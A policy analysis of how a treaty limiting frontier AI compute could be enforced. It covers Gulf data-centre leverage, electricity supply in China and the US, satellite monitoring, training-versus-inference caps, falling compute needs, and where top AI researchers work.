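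The Emirati government has good reasons not to break with Washington. It depends on American forces for protection against Iran and has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States. CSIS expects the Gulf states to seek more independence after the war but to keep their technology investments in the United States. It reports that advisers in Gulf governments now wonder whether alignment with Washington made them a target. Amazon's Gulf sites were processing targeting data for the American military while also hosting local banks. Gulf governments had little say in the decision to attack. A government with these grievances is unlikely to seize OpenAI's data centre, but it might well refuse to admit American inspectors.

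The United States has the most leverage before the chips are delivered. Khazna hasn't finished the buildings that will hold about seven-eighths of the computing power planned for Stargate UAE. The United States could make chip deliveries to those buildings conditional on permanent inspectors, location checks and a way to switch the chips off remotely. A licence application would be the obvious opportunity to ask for this. G42 currently needs no licence under the July rule, but the April deadline offers another opportunity.

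### Comparison with Malaysia and India

The Gulf has few natural advantages as a place to build AI data centres. Epoch AI notes that electricity costs more in the UAE than in the United States, and that the Gulf states account for only about 2 percent of the world's economic output. It doubts that they were ever going to host more than a tenth of the world's AI data centres, and suspects that companies build there partly to win over Gulf investors.

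Chips have so far leaked more easily from Malaysia than from the Gulf states, because many private companies import chips there and the United States did not generally enforce its licence requirement for Malaysia until November 2026. Gulf buyers needed licences from the start, so the US government knew more about who was buying. India is not in the groups of countries where the United States has been enforcing that requirement, and its economy and workforce are far larger than those of any Gulf state.

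The government of Malaysia or India would usually have to seize chips from private companies, many of them foreign, to take over the data centres on its territory. In Abu Dhabi, the national security adviser already controls the company that will probably own the chips. That makes a takeover easier, but a restriction regime would also need to persuade only one government, and could get access to nearly all the large sites through a single agreement.

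## Electricity and construction as the other limit

AI chips need buildings, cooling and a steady supply of electricity, and a country can run short of any of these before it runs short of chips. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). It plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union's total. If China could use all this power to make up for weak chips, controls on chip production would limit it less than Huawei's output suggests.

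### The case for brute force

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) argued in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, published in April 2025, that high power use hardly matters in China, which since 2011 had added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid and was short only of chips. Their example was Huawei's 384-chip system. Each of its chips has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but the system has five times as many chips as Nvidia's standard rack, so it calculates almost twice as fast. It also draws 4.1 times as much power as the rack, or about 2.5 times as much per operation.

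Wasting electricity is also cheap compared with buying chips. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that electricity cost $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. At that price, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which cost an estimated $6.4 billion, could power its computers around the clock for about $83 million a year.

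People in both China and the United States have taken up the argument. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, treats electricity as the United States' weakest point. OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap", and Elon Musk has predicted that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power. OpenAI and Musk both want to build large data centres in the United States quickly, so they have an interest in giving such warnings.

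The argument is only partly right. Cheap electricity lets a company run inefficient chips and keep old ones running longer, but the company still has to get enough chips. Linking chips into larger systems doesn't increase the supply. Huawei plans a system of 15,488 chips for late 2027, and those chips would be unavailable to other Chinese customers.

### What the Horinger site shows

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images to study the Horinger data centre for Epoch AI. They estimate that it runs about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent in computing capacity to 81,000 H100s. It is one of the largest AI data centres in China, though two others probably match or slightly exceed it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger.

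The computers at Horinger have about 170 megawatts of power, not counting cooling, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The first two buildings of Stargate UAE, with Nvidia chips, should need only about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate Colossus 2 would draw around 900 megawatts, so Horinger has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power but needs nearly a fifth as much electricity. This gap in efficiency is close to the one Patel and colleagues calculated. But nobody outside Huawei has measured the site's electricity use, and Epoch AI's figures partly depend on its assumptions about the chips.

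To match Colossus 2 with the same Ascend chips, Huawei would need about 1.6 million of them and 2.4 gigawatts of power. China could find the power, but the chips would be harder to get, since Huawei had sold only about 1.5 million Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs to all its customers by the end of March 2026.

Horinger is weaker evidence for the claim that China builds faster. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, the first building opened in June 2025, and three were running by August 2026. Epoch AI finds that the buildings took about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to full operation, and estimates 18 months for a similar building at Wuhu. Khazna finished the first two buildings of Stargate UAE about 19 months after the project was announced. Huawei may have had little reason to hurry, because about a quarter of the rack space in the surrounding development zone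 is reportedly empty.

### A year of Huawei chips in gigawatts

Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. At Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts each, they would need about 1.9 gigawatts, or 2.5 if cooling and other losses add a third. China had 4,160 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of October, 10.9 percent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). The 2.5 gigawatts would be 0.6 percent of the roughly 409 gigawatts China added in that year.

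This comparison overstates how easily China could power the chips, because about three-quarters of the new capacity is solar and wind, which generate little power on still nights, when data centres still need it. Without solar and wind, the increase was about 104 gigawatts, and the chips would need 2.4 percent of it.

Huawei's newer chips may also use more power for the same computing. Epoch AI expects a building at Horinger, due to open in early 2028, to add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The building will use the Ascend 950, which makes up most of Huawei's 2026 production. At that rate, the year's output would take 4.3 gigawatts with cooling, only about 4 percent of the new capacity that doesn't depend on sun or wind.

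China also seems to have power to spare. Its power plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than in the same period a year earlier, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). Part of the fall comes from the many new solar panels, which run for fewer hours than coal plants. But the output of large generating companies grew by only 1.8 percent while capacity grew by almost 11 percent, so demand is not outrunning supply.

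In China, the supply of chips is a much tighter limit than electricity. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has even put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make.

### Why power is scarcer in the United States

American companies need far more electricity because they get far more chips. The table compares the power needed to run one year's supply of chips with each country's average electricity output. It leaves out cooling. The American column assumes that three-quarters of Nvidia's 2026 production goes to the United States and that those chips are as efficient as the ones in the first Stargate UAE buildings.

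| | China (Huawei's chips) | United States (Nvidia's chips) |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents made in 2026 | 880,000 | about 17 million |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.8 kW |
| Power for one year's chips | 1.9 GW | 14 GW |
| Average electricity output in 2025 | 1,210 GW | about 500 GW |
| Share of that output | 0.15% | 2.7% |

Relative to its electricity supply, the United States needs about 18 times as much new power as China does. It also builds more slowly. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. The United States doesn't make enough transformers and imports many of them, some from China.

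Permits have also become an obstacle. *美国数据中心建设暂停潮或使AI有效算力年增速降至约六倍* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that at least 21 large American data-centre projects were cancelled between July and early November 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025. In August, Texas stopped issuing grid connections and air permits for data centres until it had finished an audit. Its governor-elect has promised to pause new approvals until the legislature acts, and the incoming governors of Ohio and Georgia also plan pauses.

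These pauses apply to new approvals, so sites already under construction can go ahead. Estimates of the total power of these sites range from 57 to 90 gigawatts, compared with about 60 for all the data centres operating in the country today. If the combined computing power of each year's new American chips grows 2.5-fold a year, and their computing per watt grows 1.6-fold, the new chips would need 14 gigawatts of electricity in 2026, 22 in 2027 and 34 in 2028, or 70 in total. The sites under construction would then be full around 2028, or earlier if ordinary data centres take much of the space.

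The United States probably has enough electricity for most of its chips until about 2028, though individual companies already have trouble finding sites. After that, electricity and permits will limit its computing capacity before chip supply does, unless the states ease their restrictions or companies build abroad. Nvidia, too, is short of memory, and a worse shortage would postpone that date by reducing the number of chips that need power.

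### Power as something to monitor

The Horinger study shows how much outsiders can learn without anyone's permission. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on each roof and calculated how much heat the units could remove. They excluded one of the site's three zones because its buildings had far too few cooling towers for AI chips. They could tell that other buildings were in use from coloured smears in the images, which showed that the fans were turning, and from water vapour over a tower.

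However, their estimate is too imprecise to check whether the site is obeying a ceiling on training. The 90 percent confidence interval for the site's computing power runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilisation, the site could take anywhere from seven months to more than two years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors can use satellite images to choose which buildings to visit, but they would still have to count the chips.

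An AI data centre is easier to identify by its cooling than by its size. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres, while American commercial buildings with cooling towers are mostly much larger. A small building with a row of towers is therefore unusual. Li reports that one hall in Zhengzhou, also about 2,000 square metres, holds a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI chips.

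Electricity records can supplement the images, but only if power companies share them. A steady load of 10 megawatts is also not very distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten point to smelters, paper mills and 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which draw as much as 500 megawatts. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. That seems plausible for civilian grids, though a government with a secret project could generate the power itself.

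Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred. The 39,000 chips that could reach 10^27 FLOP in two years would need only about 50 megawatts. A navy with nuclear-powered ships could supply that without using the grid, but it would still have to get rid of the heat. This is why Baker and colleagues suggest combining infrared images with inspections of suspect sites.

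Better chips make this kind of monitoring less useful over time. If computing per watt keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents now could hold about 41,000 in three years. That site, at the limit of what satellites reliably detect, could then complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in two years. An outsider cut off from new foreign chips would get much less of this improvement. If it relied on Huawei's present chips, 10 megawatts would run fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents, so it would be easier to find because it would need more power for the same amount of computing.

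### Power as something to deny

Electricity is a poor chokepoint against China. No small group of countries controls it the way South Korea and the United States control high-bandwidth memory. China has its own coal, builds its own wind turbines and solar panels, and sells transformers to the United States. An embargo on electrical equipment might well slow American data centres more than Chinese ones.

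Governments have much more power over companies on their own territory, as the Texas freeze shows. A member state could refuse grid connections to any site that doesn't admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering cheap electricity to owners who comply.

But computing power can keep growing even if the electricity supply for data centres does not. Huxiu's article considers an extreme case in which every American data centre not yet under construction is cancelled. Total capacity would stop growing at about 120 to 150 gigawatts around 2028. On the article's assumption about chip efficiency, computing power would still double every year as companies replaced old chips with better ones. The companies would also have millions of old chips to dispose of. The natural buyer would be an outsider with plenty of electricity, so a regime would have to track those chips to their next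 owners.

### When power would become China's limit

Chinese chip production would have to grow enormously before electricity limited it. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Running them at Horinger's efficiency, including cooling, would take 34 to 50 gigawatts. China plans to add an average of 300 gigawatts of capacity a year, which would yield about 100 gigawatts of steady output if the new plants ran a third of the time, as China's plants do now. AI chips would then use a third to a half of the country's new electricity. Data centres would be competing with factories and households for power, and the government would have to choose between them.

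More efficient chips would push that point further away, and large imports would bring it only slightly closer. McGuire considers a case in which China buys three million H200s in one year, which is more computing power than he expects China to be able to make in a year before 2028 or 2029. If each chip used as much power as an H100, they would need about 5 gigawatts, including cooling.

In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum discussion of Huawei's systems, one participant gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 if it masters EUV lithography while America runs short of power. That would matter a great deal in a race, but Huawei's output would threaten a restriction with a fixed ceiling much earlier. By the time electricity limited Huawei, it would be making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, about 38 to 56 times the 320,000 that members can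 leave outside the restriction under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP if training runs last 90 days.

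## Whether to count computing power for training or for running models

Every chip count so far has measured how quickly outsiders could finish a forbidden training run. Drafters chose training because, until about 2024, a frontier model came from one enormous training run. Thousands of linked chips worked in one place for months, and the model's abilities depended heavily on the total computation used. Inspectors had one large site to look for, and it used a lot of power. The finished model could be run anywhere, and running it did little to make it more capable.

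That description no longer fits well. Developers now use much more computation after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so each answer takes more computation. Companies also run many of these models at once as agents.

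The extra stages can add a lot of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but capability scores of 127 and 149. It attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

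### The argument that inference changes AI governance

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that these changes could undermine rules based on training compute. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference on a task improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. A developer could therefore obey the MIRI ceiling by training a model with 10^24 FLOP, then use 10,000 times as much inference, which might match the performance of a model trained with 10^27. That much extra inference is not absurd for a few important tasks, since OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model. But the gains often stop after inference has increased by a few orders of magnitude, and going further takes a lot of research.

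Heavy inference also limits what an outsider can do with a good model. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. This helps a regime meant to prevent large numbers of AI systems from doing research, but does little to prevent the design of a single weapon, because an outsider can devote a lot of computation to one question. Ord adds that companies can spread inference over many sites, which makes data-centre monitoring and export controls less effective.

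Developers can also use inference to make better models. They let a model think about a problem for a long time, train a new model to give the same answer immediately, and repeat this with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, and within 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the world champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was far better than any human when it could search through possible moves, and it still played at a professional level without searching. Ord warns that nobody had made the method work on that scale for language models, and that it might stall quickly. If it did work, a company could greatly improve its best model before anyone outside knew.

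Part of Ord's argument is out of date, because it considers what would happen if larger pretraining runs kept bringing only modest gains, as they did when Ord wrote. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes an opposing view, that companies had merely paused because they were short of chips and had found cheaper ways to turn computation into performance. OpenAI's data now support that view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss, while GPT-6.2 has a much lower loss than either. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the data the same way. Ord suspects that the way the loss was measured produced the shape of OpenAI's graph. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small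 amount of text.

Researchers also disagree about how much inference has contributed to recent progress. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the view in its title. One way to check is to compare growth in the cost of running models on a set of tasks with growth in the length of the tasks they can finish.

Ord doesn't want regulators to abandon training thresholds. Models with a lot of training also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems are still likely to be those trained with the most computation. A regulator could keep a high threshold for ordinary models and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models adapted for long reasoning. This would help a regime meant to scrutinise the frontier, but it wouldn't solve the problem for one meant to prevent a fixed capability, since a modest model with enough inference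 might already have that capability.

Reinforcement learning also makes training computation hard to count. Much of it consists of a model generating attempts at tasks, which looks to an inspector like serving customers. xAI reportedly used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it made Grok 4, so a cap that counted only pretraining would have missed about half the total. A training cap therefore has to include the computation used to generate answers for training. Inspectors would need to know whether the answers are used for training or sent to customers, as well as what the chips are doing.

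### Training over many sites

In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the weights after every step, so companies connect them with very fast links. A developer with scattered chips can instead give each site its own copy of the model, train the copies separately for hundreds of steps, and then average their weights. If the model has a trillion 16-bit weights, each site has to send two terabytes at every exchange. That takes less than three minutes at 100 gigabits per second, but more than four hours at 1 gigabit per second.

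Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to separate training from inference. Inspectors would let the chips in a group of, say, 128 communicate freely with each other but allow very little data in or out of the group. At 10 megabits a second, the group could send text from several thousand agents, but exchanging the corrections for the trillion-weight model would take more than 18 days. A cheat could compress the corrections, which would reduce the safety margin. They think small changes to existing technology would be enough, and inspectors would need access to the machines but not to the code.

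The method suits a high ceiling much better than a low one. By the earlier formula, 128 H100s working alone could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, so the MIRI ceiling would require smaller groups. The same 128 chips would need more than 600 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. The limit would also hinder reinforcement learning. A site can send out the model's attempts as text, but it needs updated weights to keep producing useful attempts.

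These limits apply only to chips that inspectors can visit. Anyone outside a regime can connect their sites as they like, so the regime still has to count every chip that outsiders could pool.

### What a limit on running models has to cover

An inference cap concerns every chip that can run a capable model. Sixteen H100s can run a one-terabyte model without a connection to any other cluster. The table compares what the same outside chips could do in each case. Its figure of 50 agents running at once on sixteen chips is an illustrative assumption.

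| H100s outside | Largest training run in 90 days (FLOP) | Agents running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 × 10^22 | 50 |
| 320 | 10^24 | 1,000 |
| 32,000 | 10^26 | 100,000 |
| 320,000 | 10^27 | 1 million |
| 2 million | 6 × 10^27 | about 6 million |

To stop outsiders from running even one copy of such a model, a treaty would have to keep them below sixteen chips. In a world with 20 million chips, it would have to cover 99.99992 percent of them, which no treaty could achieve. A limit on running models therefore has to tolerate some agents and aim to prevent very large numbers of them.

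Extra time helps an outsider less under a cap on inference than under a cap on training. An outsider with a tenth of the chips can complete the same training run by taking ten times as long. Waiting won't let it run ten times as many agents at once, though a smaller number of agents could eventually do the same amount of work. Old chips also stay more useful for inference than for training, because inference doesn't require linking them into one large system.

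An inference cap also has to reach many more owners, whereas a regulator could cover most of the largest training runs by watching a few companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world total. The rest ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, recommendation systems and other software, and an inference cap would have to cover those chips too.

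Scher and Thiergart say inference is difficult to monitor because inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model. They suggest keeping the weights inside well-guarded data centres and monitoring those centres closely. That could work for a new model whose weights have never left such a data centre.

### Why China's shortage is smaller for inference

To write one token, which is a word or part of a word, a chip must read the model's weights from memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each. When it serves a single user, it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so its speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read each second. In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic speed matters more.

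Nvidia's H20 shows how large the difference can be. It has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it is rated to read 4 terabytes of memory a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. If a model has 40 billion weights of one byte each, the H20 can read all of them 100 times a second and the H100 84 times, so the H20 runs the model faster for one user.

A chip can serve several users each time it reads the weights, until its arithmetic speed becomes the limit. For this model, the H20 reaches that limit at about 1,800 tokens a second and the H100 at 12,500. The H100 therefore produces more tokens than the H20 once each chip serves more than about 20 users. That threshold can be higher for long-running agents, because the chip must also read each agent's stored history separately.

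China's stock looks considerably larger when measured by memory bandwidth. Chinese companies imported H20s with the arithmetic capacity of 220,000 H100s, which works out to about 1.5 million chips. Those chips have as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s. If every other chip in the world had the H100's balance of arithmetic and bandwidth, China's stock at the end of 2025 would rise from 2 million H100-equivalents to about 3.5 million, and its share of the world total from a tenth to about a sixth.

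New production shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's lead over the Huawei chips that use Chinese-made HBM is much smaller in memory than in computing power, and that the gap between the two leads will widen by 2028. But half of Huawei's 2026 output uses slower memory, and those chips will be worse at running agents than their arithmetic speed suggests.

### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

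Researchers disagree widely about how fast the computation needed for a given capability is falling. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for the same test score twelvefold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and they warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also left out reinforcement learning.

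At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation over time, and estimates that the computation needed halves every two months. This rate measures how quickly followers can catch up, which is what a regime's members need to know about outsiders. But some of the models that first reached a level, such as Grok 3, probably used far more computation than necessary, which made them easy to match with much less. Leaving them out would probably bring the result much closer to the estimates of slower progress.

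*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses rumours of tenfold yearly efficiency gains inside AI companies. Some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A treaty that stopped runs from growing would therefore slow the gains from such methods. Davidson expects this effect to be small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and their runs don't grow much in that time.

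The table shows how each rate would affect a fixed limit. Under a 10^27 ceiling with 90-day runs, members can leave 320,000 chips outside today. The last column uses that figure to calculate how many they could leave outside after three years and still prevent a model of the same ability.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source of the rate | Years until 10^24 FLOP does what takes 10^27 today | Safe number of outside chips after three years |
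|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han | 11 | 48,000 |
| 3-fold | Lowest estimate in Barnett's collection | 6 | 12,000 |
| 10-fold | Rumours that Davidson discusses | 3 | 320 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 1.7 | 2 |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast, since it implies that two chips could replace hundreds of thousands. But even the threefold rate would make a fixed limit ineffective within a few years. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. At the threefold rate, a developer could train an equally good model within the MIRI ceiling about 15 months later.

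Data on OpenAI's models suggest that pretraining progress has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 of these models for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. They used the models' log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss, on code they had not trained on. This loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

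This doesn't mean that methods are improving seven times as fast, because larger training runs also reduce loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and used two years of accumulated research and spare chips at once. If so, the fall in loss would slow again. Broader capability measures haven't shown the same acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use many tokens of output. Less than a year of data from one company is too little to show whether the faster rate will last.

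Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave more direct evidence about limits measured in FLOP on 4 December, when he said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and that Anthropic has proposed since June that regulation of large developers' models should start at 10^25 FLOP.

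Most of the year's Claude models would therefore have been well under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. At the end of 2025, China had about sixty times as many chips as a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs. Chinese developers don't have Anthropic's methods or data, so they couldn't simply have trained sixty such models. But if the methods leaked, they would have enough chips to train models like these.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, says that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. The AI Futures Project's plan, for example, would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments monitored every cluster big enough to exploit them. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement covers most of the year's Claude models and that the largest may have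 used more.

A regime could respond by lowering its ceiling every year, though it would have to guess the rate. It could instead limit something closer to ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. They could agree not to pass a given level until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica explains that companies under such a limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

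Loss is also harder to use for calculating coverage, because an inspector inside a company can measure it but a satellite can't. Counting an outsider's chips gives only a rough idea of what loss the outsider could reach. Members might use a loss limit among themselves, but they would still need FLOP to judge the threat from outside.

### Copying a stronger model or downloading one

An outsider can save computation by training on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, because the stronger model's owner has already done most of the trial and error. Distillation does the most damage to a regime that restrains outsiders while its members keep advancing, because outsiders can train on every new model that members sell access to. If members obey the same ceiling, outsiders have no model above it to copy. Outsiders can then catch up with the permitted models using less computation,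 but they need their own research and chips to go further. Members can also limit bulk access to their models.

A training cap adopted today wouldn't affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and an outsider could run these on whatever chips it has without training anything. The cap would still prevent better models from appearing, as long as members didn't release any. But if Ord is right about inference, better ways of using long reasoning could make weights published in 2026 more dangerous in 2028 without any new training run.

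### Which quantity suits which ban

A ban on the largest new models should count training compute. The count has to include reinforcement learning and the compute other models use to generate training data, and the ceiling has to fall as methods improve. A big advantage of this approach is that members can leave most small chip owners alone and concentrate on groups that could pool enough chips for a forbidden run. At 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, such a run needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to finish in three months.

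A ban on running autonomous systems should count inference compute and measure it by memory bandwidth and capacity as well as arithmetic. If members could tolerate 100,000 agents running outside the coalition, the limit in the illustrative table would be 32,000 H100s, the same as for a 10^26 training ceiling. Measured by memory bandwidth, China had the equivalent of about 3.5 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to run roughly 11 million agents. A coalition that excluded China would therefore miss this target by an even wider margin than it would miss the training ceiling.

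The ban on running systems would also need a rule about weights. While a model's weights stay in a few guarded data centres, inspectors can count the copies and shut them down. Once outsiders have the weights, members can limit only the chips. The most useful chokepoint for new chips would then be high-bandwidth memory, which South Korean and American companies still control.

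## Whether top researchers are as concentrated as chips

Anyone outside the restriction who wants to build a forbidden system also needs people who know how. The United States has most of the world's AI chips but only about a third of the world's leading AI researchers. More of these researchers now work in China than in any other country, and more than half earned their first degree in China.

The best recent count is in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They define the elite as the 25,677 people with papers accepted at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the field's largest conference. They traced the education and employers of more than 10,000 of them, using the country of a person's first degree as a rough measure of origin. The Economist used a similar method on a random sample of 600 papers from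 the same conference and found that 51 percent of the authors had started in China, compared with Carnegie's 57 percent.

| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power, from customs and production records | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Where NeurIPS 2025 authors work (Carnegie Endowment) | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| Where first authors at NeurIPS 2025 work (The Economist) | 31% | 37% | 31% |
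| Where NeurIPS 2025 authors took their first degree (Carnegie Endowment) | 13% | 57% | 30% |

The first-author shares come from The Economist's list of countries, which has 2,152 first authors in China and 1,810 in the United States. The bank MUFG, which reprinted part of the list, traces it to NeurIPS and Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* gives much larger totals, 12,046 for China and 9,058 for the United States, because it counts every author and apparently counts some people more than once. China leads the United States by 19 percent among first authors and by 33 percent in Paper Copilot's totals.

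This is a recent change. In 2019, 59 percent of a smaller sample of NeurIPS authors worked in the United States and 11 percent in China, as Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

### Who counts as a top researcher

Publishing at NeurIPS is a loose measure of who is a top researcher. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, and a student who helped with one paper counts as much as the designer of a leading model. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the predecessor of the Carnegie study, separately covers a stricter group, roughly the top 2 percent of researchers. According to EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration*, 57 percent of that group worked in the United States in 2022, compared with 46 percent of the wider sample. The United States may therefore still lead among the very best researchers.

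Conference counts also miss people who don't publish. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while more and more of the best American researchers work for secretive companies. These counts are therefore probably least accurate for the people who know most about training the largest models.

Looser definitions give very different totals. The data firm Digital Science counts 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States and 51,000 in China, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Stanford HAI, which uses another firm's data and leaves China out, counts 220,520 "top AI authors and inventors" in the United States, almost sixteen times Digital Science's figure.

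Measures of output avoid some of these problems. Stanford HAI credits China with 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 and 30 notable models in 2025, compared with America's 50. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that mainland China provided about 44 percent of the contributions from the top 50 institutions at ICLR, another leading conference, in 2026. By each of these measures, China's share is at least three times its share of the chips.

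### What an alliance without China would cover

The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea together have 2,167 of the first authors on The Economist's list, 15 more than China. The list has no separate entry for Taiwan. If every country except China joined, the regime would cover about 60 percent of the researchers, compared with 90 percent of the computing power.

As with chips, the number of researchers left outside a restriction matters more than the share. DeepSeek's seven main papers have 356 authors in total, a rough guide to how many people a strong laboratory needs. If 41 percent of NeurIPS authors work in China, that is about 10,500 people, enough for almost thirty such groups. A regime would have to cover 98.6 percent of the world's NeurIPS authors to leave fewer than 356 outside. Britain and South Korea each have about three times that many, so even a treaty that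 included the United States and China would leave too many outside if either Britain or South Korea stayed out.

The test is too strict, because most conference authors have never trained a large model and couldn't replace DeepSeek's engineers. But it suggests that a regime can't make researchers scarce the way it might make chips scarce. Dozens of countries have too few chips for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, but many of them have enough capable people to start a laboratory if someone supplied the chips.

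### Where DeepSeek's staff trained, and who stays in America

Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of DeepSeek's 356 authors in a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution. They found affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 of those, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. The 80 who had spent time at an American institution were the most cited group, so American training helped the company. But ten of the 31 people who contributed to all seven DeepSeek papers in the study had never worked or studied outside China.

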